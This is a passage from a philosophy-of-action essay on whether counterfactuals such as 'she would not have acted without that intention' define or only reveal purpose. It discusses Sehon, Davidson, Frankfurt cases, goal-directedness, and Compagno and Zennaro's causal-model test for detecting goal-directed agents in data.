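
Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's minimal sets solve both problems, just as they did for Louis and his two victims. Removing either aim leaves the trip worthwhile, but removing both makes it worth −2. The petrol and the drink form a minimal set, so each counts as intended. The car wash isn't in the set because removing it makes no difference.

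But minimal sets leave out aims that matter without being decisive. Suppose the drink is worth only 1, so the trip is worth 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Without the petrol it would be worth −1, and without the drink it would be worth 1. The petrol forms a minimal set by itself, so the definition implies that she didn't go for the drink. The numbers would be the same whether the drink was just a bonus or she went mainly for petrol and partly for a drink, and the definition is right only in the first case.

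Kamm's version of the Counterfactual Test handles partial aims better, because it requires only that the agent would have *some* reason not to act. If there were no drinks at the service station, the woman would have less reason to go, even though she would still go. The drink therefore counts as an aim whether it is worth 1 or 3. Duff's test gives a similar answer, since he allows that an action can partly fail. If she went for both petrol and a drink, a trip that gets her only petrol has partly failed.

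But Kamm's test may include too much. *Intention in Action* describes a teacher who fails Pat's essay because it deserves to fail. He is annoyed with Pat and would be pleased if the grade hurt her, but he insists that this isn't why he is failing her. If the grade were not going to hurt her, failing her would be slightly less attractive to him. If that counts as "some reason not to do the act", then by Kamm's test he intends to hurt her, and every welcome side effect becomes an aim. Kamm could reply that the teacher doesn't treat Pat's feelings as a reason. That seems right, but then we can't apply the test without knowing which effects he treats as reasons, which is what we wanted to find out.

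Kamm recognises a practical version of this difficulty. She says we rarely have access to a state's reasons apart from their effects on what it does, and suggests looking at records of how it reached its decisions and at its choices between otherwise equal options. If a state switches from one military plan to another that is no more effective but kills more members of an ethnic group, the switch is evidence that it intends to destroy the group.

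This is a good way to detect an aim that other reasons would hide, but it shows most directly what the *switch* was for. Suppose the woman can choose between two service stations and picks the one with the nicer view. She chose it over the other for the view. But she may not have gone out for the view, and if only one station had been open, the view would have played no part in her decision.

### Aims and interveners held in reserve

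Sometimes the second aim isn't active but would have become active without the first, as with the woman who would have gone to the shop for bread if she hadn't gone for milk. The intention counterfactual is false in these cases too, but for a different reason, and they are easy to confuse with cases where both aims are active.

Three men each return a lost wallet. The first does it both for the reward and because he thinks it is right. The second does it only because he thinks it is right, but would have done it for the reward if he hadn't cared about doing right. The third does it only for the reward, but would have done it because he thought it was right if there had been no reward. Each man would still have returned the wallet if either one of these motives had been missing, but not if both had been.

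We therefore can't use these counterfactuals to tell the three men apart. A minimal set doesn't help if we build it from what each man values, because all three may value the reward and the principle equally. We would then attribute both aims to all three, although two of them each acted on only one.

Halpern and Pearl's account of causation does distinguish them, provided we know which motives were active. In Halpern's 2015 version, we can check whether one event caused another by holding some other variables at their actual values, as we did with the intention to buy bread in the model of the trip to the shop. If we remove only the second man's principle, he goes after the money and still returns the wallet. If we also hold fixed that he wasn't after the money, he keeps the wallet. So the principle, not the reward, was a cause of his returning it.

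For the first man, both motives are active. If we remove the principle and hold the reward fixed, he still returns the wallet, so we have to remove both to change what he does. On the 2015 version, the two motives together are then the cause and each is part of it, which matches the result we get from minimal sets for the petrol and the drink. Holding things fixed therefore solves the problem of back-up aims, but we need sets of aims when two are active at once.

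The drawback is that we have to know that the first man was after the reward and the second man wasn't. Their behaviour may sometimes show this. If the owner only pays people who ring the bell, the first man will probably ring it, while the second may put the wallet through the letterbox and leave. But this is a difference in *how* each man returned the wallet, and the original counterfactual is only about whether he would have returned it.

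Another kind of backup comes from outside the agent. In 1969 Frankfurt described a case in which Black wants Jones to do something. Black prefers not to interfere, but if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise, he will make sure that Jones does it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Frankfurt used the story to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done anything else.

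Suppose the woman turns on the stove to boil water while Black watches. Had she not intended to boil water, Black would have made her turn it on anyway. The intention counterfactual therefore seems false, even though Black had no effect on her and she clearly turned on the stove to boil water.

Whether the counterfactual really is false depends on what Black would have done. If he would have stimulated the nerves in her arm, her hand would have turned the knob, but she wouldn't have turned it, for the same reason that the neurophysiologist's patient doesn't raise her arm. It would still be true that without the intention *she* would not have turned on the stove. Buckareff argues that directly manipulating someone's brain to make her decide to do something also undermines her intentional agency. If he is right, the counterfactual would still be true if Black would have intervened in that way.

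It fails if the intervener uses ordinary threats. If the woman hadn't intended to boil water, Black would have told her to light the stove or lose her job, and she would have lit it to keep her job. That would have been her own act, with a different purpose, so the counterfactual is false. Black's threat works like a back-up aim, and the same repair deals with it. If we suppose that she doesn't intend to boil water and that Black does nothing, as in the actual case, she leaves the stove off.

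Guidance gives the right answer without this extra supposition. Even with Black in the next room, the woman was controlling her own hand, and if the knob had been stiff she would have turned it harder. Di Nucci discusses a similar case, in which an invisible superhero stands ready to correct the path of a killer's bullet but doesn't need to. He thinks the killer may still be guiding the shot, although the superhero may be guiding it too, in which case both kill the victim intentionally.

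The table lists the main cases. The second column shows whether the act is purposeful, and the third shows whether the intention counterfactual is true.

| Case | Did she do it for that? | Is the counterfactual true? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her hands tremble because she intends to propose | No | Yes | Apply it only to acts |
| She phones her sister because she intends to propose | No | Yes | Check the effect counterfactuals too |
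| The climber loses his grip at the thought of dropping his partner | No | Yes | Require guidance or sensitivity |
| The planners bomb only because deaths will delay rebuilding | Disputed | Only if they intend the deaths | Ask whether they would do anything extra to kill, though a refusal isn't decisive |
| She drives out for petrol and a drink, and either is enough | Yes, for both | No, for either | Use minimal sets, or ask whether she would have some reason not to go |
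| He returns a wallet on principle, with the reward in reserve | Yes, on principle | No | Hold the back-up aim inactive |
| She lights the stove to boil water while Black waits with a threat | Yes | No | Hold Black inactive, or look for guidance |

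## Do counterfactuals make behaviour purposeful, or only reveal that it is?

When a woman lights the stove to boil water, it is usually also true that she wouldn't have lit it without that intention. Someone who connects these two facts could be making any of three claims:

- The counterfactual is evidence of her purpose.
- The counterfactual is true whenever someone acts for a purpose, and only then.
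- Acting for a purpose consists in the counterfactual's being true.

The woman who drove out for both petrol and a drink is a counterexample to the claim that purpose and the counterfactual always go together, and so is the woman who phoned her sister. They are also counterexamples to the claim that purpose consists in the counterfactual, because if it did, the two would always go together. They don't refute the claim that the counterfactual is evidence of purpose, because good evidence is sometimes misleading. Even if someone revised the counterfactual so that no counterexamples remained, that wouldn't show that purpose consists in it, just as having a heart wouldn't consist in having kidneys even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys.

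Compagno seems to make the strongest claim. He calls his counterfactual a definition and says that, in his example of eating well, it expresses all there is to the idea that health is the aim. Both sides in the older debate about reasons and causes would disagree, because they accept counterfactuals much like his but think something else makes them true.

### Davidson's challenge

Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, repeats an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants revenge on his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. He mows this morning for only one of these reasons. What makes it true that he did it for convenience, say, and not for revenge? Davidson answers that Al's wish for convenience caused the mowing. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another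 answer, and philosophers call the demand for one Davidson's challenge.

Compagno responds that Davidson wrongly expects every act to have exactly one effective reason, when people often want several effects at once. People do often want several effects, but this doesn't meet the challenge, because Al's wish for revenge was idle this morning and we still need to know what its idleness consists in.

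Löhrer doubts that Davidson can meet his own challenge. Davidson held that causation relates events however we describe them, and that every case of it falls under a strict law, which we can state only in physical terms. Löhrer argues that this guarantees a physical cause for the mowing but doesn't help us pick out the reason that explains it. He is right that it gives us no method for finding the reason, but Davidson was saying what makes an explanation true. A related worry, which is harder to answer, is that if an event in Al's brain causes the mowing by virtue of its physical properties, the fact that it is also a wish for convenience may play no part.

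### Sehon's answer

Scott Sehon defends the main alternative in *Teleological Realism* (2005) and *Free Will and Action Explanation* (2016). He holds that "in order to" explanations don't reduce to causal ones. We identify someone's goal by finding the interpretation that makes the most rational sense of her. The act should be a good way of reaching the goal, and the goal should be worth reaching from her point of view. Löhrer illustrates this with Sally, who presses a key on her laptop and deletes a paper she is about to submit. The interpretation that she made a mistake makes more sense of her overall, because she cares about the paper and believes that the key will save it, even though pressing it is an excellent way to delete the file.

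This method has trouble with cases like Al's. If he values revenge more than convenience, the search for the most valuable goal leads to revenge, even if he mowed for convenience. Sehon's reply is to look at what Al would have done in other circumstances, using a different counterfactual from Compagno's:

*Had B required C instead of A, she would have done C.*

Sehon adds "other things being equal" to the counterfactual, since a woman who would walk to the corner for coffee might not walk ten miles for it. The counterfactual is true of the effect the woman at the stove intended, but not of the side effect, warming the kitchen. She would have used an electric kettle if boiling water had required one, but she wouldn't have turned on a heater if warming the kitchen had required it.

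Sehon's counterfactual also gives the right answer about the woman who went to the shop for milk and hadn't noticed that she was out of bread. If getting milk had required going to a farm, she would have gone there, but if getting bread had required going to a bakery, she would still have gone to the shop. The intention counterfactual failed here because, without her intention to get milk, she would have formed an intention to get bread. Sehon's counterfactual avoids this problem by keeping her intentions the same and changing what she has to do to achieve the goal.

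The word "instead" is important. The woman who phoned her sister would have done almost anything that her proposal required. But if it had required writing a letter, she would have written the letter and still phoned her sister, because she wasn't phoning in order to propose.

Sehon's counterfactual is still fallible. Suppose Al mows only for convenience, but then learns that mowing won't bother his neighbour and that playing the trumpet will. This news might revive his wish for revenge, and he might play the trumpet. The counterfactual would then be true of revenge even though he didn't mow for revenge.

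Löhrer, who sides with Sehon and denies that reasons explain actions by causing them, gives a longer list of counterfactuals that should hold when someone goes to a café to meet friends. One is that he would not have gone if he had not had the goal of meeting them, which is almost word for word the intention counterfactual. Davidson could accept it too, so its truth can't settle whether he or Löhrer is right.

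### What makes the counterfactual true?

Mele objects that a counterfactual needs some actual fact to make it true. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, applies the objection to the café. According to Mele, even if every test suggests that the man went there to meet his friends, we don't know that he directed his behaviour at that goal until we know what led him to do so.

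Sehon agrees that something must make the counterfactuals true. He thinks they are true because the man directed his behaviour at meeting his friends, and that we can't explain this fact in other terms. So for Sehon, as for Davidson, the counterfactuals only reveal a purpose the act already has.

Mele develops the point with the story of Norm, who is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body and move it up the ladder exactly as he intends. If he changed his mind, they would let go. The climb fits Norm's goals and the usual counterfactuals seem to hold, but Mele denies that Norm is acting. Sehon replies that he is, partly because we would hold him responsible if he had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger. This isn't very persuasive, because we might well blame Norm for deciding to shoot, but whether he is responsible for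 the shot seems to depend on whether he fired it.

Löhrer has twice described the debate as a stalemate. In 2006 he thought each side had a problem it couldn't solve. Causalists couldn't explain in causal terms what goes wrong in deviant chains such as the climber's, and teleologists had trouble saying how to weigh the counterfactual situations. In 2016 he argued that causalists can name a causal fact that makes their explanations true, that teleologists can name a teleological one, and that neither side has an argument against the other without independent evidence. He nevertheless goes on to prefer the teleological view, mainly because of deviant chains.

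Causalists seem to have a slightly better account than Sehon of what makes the explanations true. Löhrer himself says that nobody would deny that intentions, or the brain states that correspond to them, help to cause behaviour. A causalist can say that the reason someone acted on is the one that helped to cause the behaviour. Sehon has to add a further kind of fact that we can't explain. That drawback may be worth accepting if causalists can never deal with deviant chains.

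### Intentions as difference-makers

Causalists still need to show that an intention causes an act *as* an intention, and not just because of the physical properties of a brain state. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) offer a counterfactual answer. On their account, a state makes the difference to a behaviour if, across the relevantly similar possible situations, the behaviour occurs wherever the state is present and doesn't occur wherever the state is absent. The intention counterfactual covers only the situations where the state is absent. To keep the first condition from being trivial, they relax Lewis's centring assumption, which would make that condition true whenever the state and the behaviour both actually occur.

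Suppose the woman's intention to boil water consists, this evening, in a particular pattern N of firing neurons. If she had lacked the intention, she wouldn't have lit the stove. But if N had been absent, a slightly different pattern that amounts to the same intention would most likely have occurred, and she would still have lit it. So whether she lights the stove depends on her intention rather than on N. This reverses the worry about Al's brain, because the mental description picks out the cause better than the physical one.

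The account answers Davidson's challenge in simple cases. If Al would have mowed without his wish for revenge but not without his wish for convenience, then convenience made the difference. The account doesn't help when the wish he didn't act on would have been enough to make him mow, since he would then have mowed with either wish alone.

It also complicates the causalist's diagnosis, which is that the counterfactual is true *because* the intention causes the act. If causing something just is making this kind of difference to it, the diagnosis only restates the counterfactual. A causalist who wants an explanation needs causation to involve something more, such as a physical process from the woman's brain to her hand. A causalist who is content with difference-making can agree with Compagno that the counterfactual is part of what acting for a purpose consists in, and will reject only his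 further claim that intentions aren't causes.

### Defining purpose by intention

Every version of the intention counterfactual uses "intend" or "want", and so risks explaining purpose in terms of purpose. The clearest example is one of Compagno's 2024 formulations, which uses the term it defines. It says that an effect of an act is intended if the act would not have happened had the effect *not been intended*. The version with "want" is better, because people can want something without doing anything to get it.

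But to intend or want something is already to be directed at it. Tugby (2024) makes the same point about machines in *The property of goal-directedness*. If we say a missile has a goal because its designers intended it to, we have explained one teleological notion with another.

How serious this is depends on what we want to explain. Defining a widow as a woman whose spouse has died uses the idea of marriage, which is a fault only if we are trying to explain marriage. Similarly, the intention counterfactual can explain how an intention gives a purpose to some acts and not others. Suppose a woman intends to get fit this year, and one morning she runs for a bus. Running makes her fitter, but she would have run for the bus without that intention, so getting fit wasn't the purpose of the run. The counterfactual may therefore help to explain what makes an act purposeful, but it doesn't explain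 how anything, including an intention, comes to be directed at a goal.

Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, argues that purposefulness comes before intention. To act on a prior intention, a person has to know what would count as carrying it out, which means seeing her future behaviour as a process with an end. For example, someone can intentionally buy a lottery ticket but can't intentionally win the lottery, however much she wants to, because winning is only a consequence of what she does. Huoranszki concludes that the purposive structure of behaviour can't derive from prior mental states.

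This seems to show that a person needs the idea of means and ends to form intentions, but it doesn't show that behaviour has ends before anyone intends anything. An engineer must understand what a new machine would do before she can plan to build it, but the machine doesn't exist before the plan.

A further problem arises when B is already part of the description of A. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects that Sehon confuses describing an act with explaining it. If we say that someone is waving to a friend, we have already said what she means by moving her arm. We explain the wave by saying that her friend waved first, which needn't mention a goal. The counterfactual about her intention is trivial here. If she hadn't intended to wave, she wouldn't have waved, because her arm would merely have moved. To be informative, the counterfactual must connect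 an act with an effect that isn't part of its description. For example, describing someone as lighting a stove doesn't already say that she is boiling water.

### Defining interventions by action

The other charge of circularity concerns the causal models. Compagno quotes von Wright's (1971) definition of cause in terms of action, on which p is a cause of q if we could bring about q by doing p, or remove or prevent q by suppressing p. Compagno also endorses what he calls the "principle of Anscombe", that there is no action without intention. Together these seem to make the account circular, because we explain intention with a counterfactual and evaluate the counterfactual with an intervention, which is an action and so requires an intention.

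The circularity disappears if interventions don't have to be actions. Pearl's definition, as *Intuitionistic $j$-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (2025) restates it, is purely mathematical, so the altered equations can have a solution without anyone doing anything to the woman's brain.

James Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, says what an intervention would have to be like in the world. Roughly, an event I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

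1. I causes X to have the value it has.
2. I overrides the usual causes of X.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of the causes of Y that act by other routes.

For example, a clap of thunder might make the woman forget what she came into the kitchen to do. The thunder is an intervention on her intention with respect to the stove, provided that it doesn't also scare her away from the stove or tend to come on evenings when she would leave it off for some other reason. No agent carries out this intervention. Woodward's definition uses the word "causes", so it can't explain causation to someone who doesn't already have the concept, but it doesn't rely on the concept of intention.

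This reply deals with the first half of the counterfactual, "had she not intended B". The second half, "she would not have *done* A", still mentions an act. If acts are by definition things people do with an intention, the account is still partly circular. We could rewrite the second half to say only that the stove's knob would not have turned. But the counterfactual would then also be true if her plans made her hand tremble and the trembling turned the knob, and we would need guidance or something like it to exclude such cases.

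### Creatures without intentions

A spider spins a web to catch flies. Suppose it has no intentions. The intention counterfactual is then false, because the spider spins the web without intending to catch flies. It follows that the spider doesn't spin the web in order to catch flies.

One could accept this and say that only some animals really have goals, which is roughly Sehon's view. According to Stoutland, Sehon denies that a wasp directs its behaviour at goals, because its evolutionary niche explains its behaviour well enough. But he accepts that a cat does, because its behaviour is more complex and things such as eating or getting outside are plausibly of value to it. Another option is to credit spiders and bees with intentions, which Huoranszki finds incredible. Other philosophers have tried to explain goals without mentioning intention at all.

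Charles Taylor proposed in 1964 that behaviour is purposive when it occurs because the situation requires it for some goal. A bird fetches moss because its nest needs a lining. The nest's present state explains the behaviour, so no future event has to cause it. If the nest had needed mud, the bird would have fetched mud. This is Sehon's counterfactual without any reference to mental states. But creatures often don't do what the situation requires. If a woman is trying to boil water and the gas has run out, she needs a new canister, but if she doesn't know this, she will keep turning the knob. To explain her behaviour, Taylor's account has to refer to what she *believes* the goal requires, which brings mental states back in.

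Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of functions bases a thing's function on its history. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Wright applied the same pattern to behaviour, so that a creature does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to do so. Spiders spin webs because webs have caught flies, which allowed their ancestors to survive and reproduce. This resembles the removed-effect counterfactual, but it is true of the lineage and not of the individual. Spiders wouldn't spin webs if webs had never caught flies, though an individual spider would still spin one if webs stopped catching flies tonight.

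Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that something can meet Wright's conditions without having a purpose. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and knocking him out is a consequence of the leak, but that isn't what the leak is for.

Ernest Nagel looked at how a system works now instead of its history. Tugby summarises the "system-property" view that Nagel and others held. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent behaviour makes up for disturbances within some range. A falcon chasing a pigeon has both properties, as does a heat-seeking missile and, arguably, a thermostat. Designers' intentions don't matter on this view, so a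 weapon might be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer didn't intend that.

The view has difficulty with failure. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Nothing it actually does shows that it is after a mouse rather than a bird. The obvious remedy is a counterfactual: if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it. But Tugby gives cases where this is wrong in both directions:

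- The owner would have offered the cat salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The counterfactual is false, but the cat was waiting for a mouse.
- If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for that. The corresponding counterfactual about cream is true, but the cat wasn't waiting for cream.

Requiring the cat to keep its present desires would solve the salmon case, but not the case of a bird of prey that always misses because strange shadows confuse it. If we then add "unless something prevents it", the counterfactual becomes trivial, since any creature will reach any outcome unless something prevents it.

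Tugby compares these cases with attempts to define dispositions such as fragility. A wire can be live even if a device would cut the power the moment anyone touched it. The intervener Black, who steps in only if someone lacks the right intention, raises the same kind of problem for the intention counterfactual. Many philosophers now think that a disposition makes certain counterfactuals true rather than consisting in them. Tugby suggests the same of goal-directedness. It might be a real power of some complex systems, directed at an outcome whether or not the systems ever reach it. He doesn't claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible.

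This allows for failure, but it does little to explain what makes the cat's power a power to catch mice rather than to get cream. Tugby also acknowledges a problem with impossible goals. People try to do impossible things, such as squaring the circle, but it is unclear how anything could have a power to do the impossible.

In 2006, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan considered what teleological causation would be if it were a basic feature of nature. If becoming an oak were an acorn's end in this sense, we could predict much of what the acorn does from that end and what helps the acorn reach it. Presumably the acorn would also have grown differently if becoming an oak had required that. Sehon's counterfactual would then be true of the acorn without any intention, selection or feedback mechanism behind it. Several quite different things could therefore make the counterfactual true, and we have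 to study acorns to find out which of them applies in their case.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Perhaps nothing in the creature itself determines what its goal is. Dennett's intentional stance, which Compagno adopts, treats goals as part of a way of predicting behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we therefore can't measure goal-directedness objectively. They think we can measure how well some model fits a system, but not what the system's goal is.

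Rajcic and Søgaard's targets include a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, on which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it is optimal for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every route is equally useless, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. They also ask what exactly a mouse wants when it runs towards cheese. It might want this piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or just to stop feeling hungry.

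Neither example shows that goals depend on the observer. The mouse in the empty maze is in the same position as Scheffler's cat. We can ask what it would have done if there had been cheese, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. There may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only cheese of this kind, but it can still be a fact that the mouse isn't running towards the cheese in order to reach the wall behind it.

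Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small artificial neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal, but concede that the failure may be due to the classifiers. Even if it isn't, many different patterns of firing neurons could likewise amount to the intention to boil water, and on List and Menzies's account this doesn't stop the intention from making a difference.

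Their evidence from biology is more of a problem for the intention counterfactual. In research they cite, mice learned to reach goals by tracking their progress through a task, apparently without representing the goal explicitly. If a mouse has no state that represents the cheese, there may be no particular state to remove when we suppose it didn't intend to get the cheese. We can still remove the cheese, or move it and see whether the mouse changes course.

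For someone who follows Dennett, "had she not intended B" is difficult to interpret even when the agent is a person. If intending to boil water just means behaving in ways that we can best predict by attributing that aim, then lighting the stove is part of the behaviour that justifies the attribution. Supposing that the woman lacked the intention could therefore involve supposing that she didn't light the stove, and the counterfactual might be true only for that reason. Compagno can avoid this by relying on the removed-effect and supplied-effect counterfactuals, which don't mention intention, but he would then have to give up the intention counterfactual as his definition of purpose.

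## Can data show that someone is acting for a goal?

A woman who heats her room only to keep warm would leave the heating off if the room were going to be warm anyway. This is a supplied-effect counterfactual. It predicts that her heating should be on more often in bad weather than in good, which we can record without knowing what she thinks. In *Final models*, Compagno uses a small example of this kind to argue that we can detect goals in ordinary observational data.

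### A room with four possible states

The example is a simpler version of the earlier heating model, with a single temperature and no variable for the intention. Weather and Heating are both background factors, and two equations give the rest:

- Temperature = Weather + Heating
- Bill = Heating

As before, 1 stands for good weather, heating that is on, a warm room or a high bill, and a temperature of 2 means a hot room. The four variables could combine in 24 ways (2 × 2 × 3 × 2), but the equations allow only four. Compagno's idea is that a goal rules out some of the four, just as the causal laws ruled out the other twenty. The table shows which states remain under each of five goals.

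| Weather | Heating | Temperature | Bill | T = 1 | T below 2 | T above 0 | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Compagno also prints a table for the goal T = 1, but its bill column wrongly lists the bill as cheap when the heating is on and expensive when it is off, which contradicts Bill = Heating. The values above follow the equation, as do those in his other tables.

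Someone who wants the room exactly warm turns the heating on whenever the weather is bad and never when it is good, so we can predict either variable from the other, even though nothing in the equations connects them. Compagno takes this dependence as evidence of her goal. It would not appear if the heating came on at random. It also doesn't appear when someone cares only about the bill, because she keeps the heating at one setting whatever the weather.

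He says the other two temperature goals make heating and weather dependent too. This is true only if the agent uses all the freedom her goal leaves her. Someone who merely wants to avoid a hot room could leave the heating off all year, and her records would look like those of a person saving money.

We also need enough data. Compagno and Zennaro illustrate this with four observations, in which the heating is on all three times the weather is bad and off the one time it is good. A heater that came on at random half the time would match the weather this well in one out of sixteen such sets.

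### Twin models

Compagno and Zennaro turn the example into a general method. They define an "intentional intervention", written do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), where X is the variable the agent controls, Y is one of its effects, and f is a rule that determines what she does for each value of Y. For instance, X could be the heating, Y the temperature, and f the rule "turn it on if the room would be cold". The construction works like this:

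1. Take a causal model of the room as it would run if nobody interfered, and find the background conditions that fit the value y that Y has in it.
2. Copy every variable, keeping the same equations and the same background conditions. A star marks the copies.
3. In the copy, delete the equation for X⋆ and replace it with X⋆ = f(y), taking y from the original.

The result is a "structural final model". The starred copy represents what actually happens, which is what an investigator records. The original represents what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, which nobody observes. In ordinary counterfactual reasoning, by contrast, we observe what happens without the intervention and imagine what would happen with it. An arrow runs from the original temperature to the actual heating, but no arrow runs back from the copy to the original, so the model has no loop.

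The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph and that she acts much faster than the background conditions change. If the weather could change while the radiators were still warming up, the two halves of the model would no longer share background conditions.

Compagno and Zennaro argue that the agent responds to the temperature she expects, not to the weather. She may look out of the window, but only to estimate how warm the room would get. If she expected to be cold on a sunny day, she would still turn on the heating.

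### Detecting an agent at a collider

The room's temperature is a collider, because both the weather and the heating affect it. Nothing else in the graph links those two causes, so they should be independent in the data. If they turn out to be dependent, Compagno and Zennaro say that either the graph is wrong or somebody is intervening. An investigator who is sure of the graph should conclude that somebody is intervening.

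In the final model, the dependence arises because the same background conditions fix both the actual weather and the weather in the original model. The weather in the original model affects how warm the room would have been, and the agent sets the heating accordingly. Compagno and Zennaro prove that this connection exists in any simple collider when the agent responds to the common effect by setting one of its causes. They suggest that a search for such violations might never produce false positives, though it will miss some agents.

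They tried this on simulated data. Good weather had a probability of one half, and so did the heater's being on when left alone. With no agent, 10,000 data points passed a standard test for independence between heating and weather. They then added an agent who turns the heating on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and in another 10,000 points the two were dependent. (Their appendix goes on to list the actual heating and weather as unconnected in the final model. This must be a misprint, since their own proof traces the path between them.)

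It's worth working out what this simulated agent does. There are four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater if left alone | Room if left alone | Agent's setting | Actual room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Bad | On | Warm | Off | Cold |
| Good | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Good | On | Hot | Off | Warm |

In the second case, the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room, so the agent sees no need to turn it on. But her setting replaces the heater's own, so her decision not to turn it on keeps it off, and the room ends up cold.

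So the room is cold in one case out of four, as often as it would have been without her. She has only prevented it from being hot. If her goal is to avoid the cold, she could achieve it every time by also turning on the heating when the room would be warm. If she wants the room exactly warm, no rule based only on the untouched temperature can succeed in more than three cases out of four. A room that would be warm might be warm because of the weather or because of the heater, and she would need a different setting for each.

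The test still detects her. She has the heating on in half of the bad-weather cases and in none of the others, so the correlation between heating and good weather is about −0.58. An agent who turned the heating on only when the room would already be hot would produce a correlation of +0.58, and he would be cold whenever the weather was bad. The test therefore shows that the heating depends on what the temperature would have been, but not that this dependence helps anyone reach a goal.

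The simulation would be more convincing with a heater that stays off until someone touches it. The second and fourth cases would then disappear, and the same rule would keep the room warm every time.

### Hidden causes and missing records

Suppose nobody pays attention to the temperature, and a timer runs the heating from October to March. The weather is bad in 80% of hours in those months and in 20% of hours in the rest of the year. The heating is therefore on in 80% of bad-weather hours and 20% of good-weather hours, which gives a correlation of −0.6 between heating and good weather. This is about as strong as the dependence the simulated agent produced, but here it comes from a confounder, the season.

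Compagno and Zennaro exclude such cases by assuming that the background factors are mutually independent, which is a strong assumption for real data. In *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe hidden common causes and selective sampling as pervasive, and give an example from genetics. Researchers grow cells for several generations before measuring how active their genes are. Fast-growing cells take over the culture, so if two genes both affect growth, their activity can be correlated in the surviving cells even though neither gene affects the other. Someone who trusted a graph with no link between the genes and overlooked the selection would have to attribute the correlation to an agent.

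In the heating example, selecting records can produce exactly the same pattern as a goal. If the heater comes on at random, but we keep only the records from hours when the room was warm, the two remaining states are those that fit the goal T = 1. No statistical test on the remaining rows could distinguish this filter from a person who always gets the temperature right. However, the filter discards about half the hours, so a complete log with a time on every entry would distinguish the two cases.

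Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, make this resemblance the basis of a method. They want to divide recordings of skilled behaviour into subtasks, and they treat each subgoal as a common effect of the situation and the action. To go on a picnic, for example, you have to shop first and then drive to the park, so recordings of successful picnics contain that sequence. Their tests compare what happens to the link between situation and action once we hold a third variable fixed:

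- If the third variable is a common cause or an intermediate step, the link disappears.
- If it is a common effect, such as a subgoal, the link remains.

The simplest form of the method assumes that only one of these structures is present and that it doesn't change over time. The method would help with the timer, since heating and weather are independent within each season. But it can't distinguish a goal from a biased record, because Qiu and colleagues represent both with the same graph.

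### Thermostats

The simulated agent's rule, "turn the heating on if the temperature would be below 0.5", is much like a thermostat's. A thermostat would also make heating and weather dependent, even in an empty house. Compagno accepts that we can attribute goals to thermostats, so he could say that the test had detected a goal. But a positive result would then be much weaker evidence that *someone* is acting for a goal.

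Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how strange the data from such devices can look. He simulates a simple feedback controller with these equations:

- Rate of change of O = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

In a heated room, P is the temperature, R the dial setting, O the heater's output and D everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather. The constant k determines how fast the controller reacts. The output rises whenever the room is colder than the dial setting and falls whenever it is warmer.

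Kennaway held R constant, let the disturbance D vary at random and ran the controller for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlation between output and disturbance was −0.999, although the controller has no sensor for the disturbance. The correlation between output and temperature was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The controller cancels almost every disturbance, so its output moves opposite to the disturbance while the temperature barely changes.

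The same thing happens in Compagno's room if someone keeps it at a constant warm temperature. Because the temperature never varies, how much she heats the room can't correlate with it, even though warmth is her goal. Her heating does correlate perfectly with the weather, which it doesn't affect, and with the bill, which she doesn't care about.

This makes it harder to learn the causal graph from the same data. Many methods for doing so assume "faithfulness", which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Kennaway argues that control systems routinely violate this assumption, because their function is to remove the correlations on which the methods rely. Collecting more data doesn't help, and measuring most of the disturbances doesn't help much. In another simulation, the known disturbances made up 90% of the variation, but the sum of these disturbances and the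 output had a correlation of only 0.13 with the temperature.

Compagno and Zennaro's test therefore needs a graph from another source, such as physics or records from when nobody was controlling the room. Qiu and colleagues assume faithfulness as well, so their tests may fail when people control something very well.

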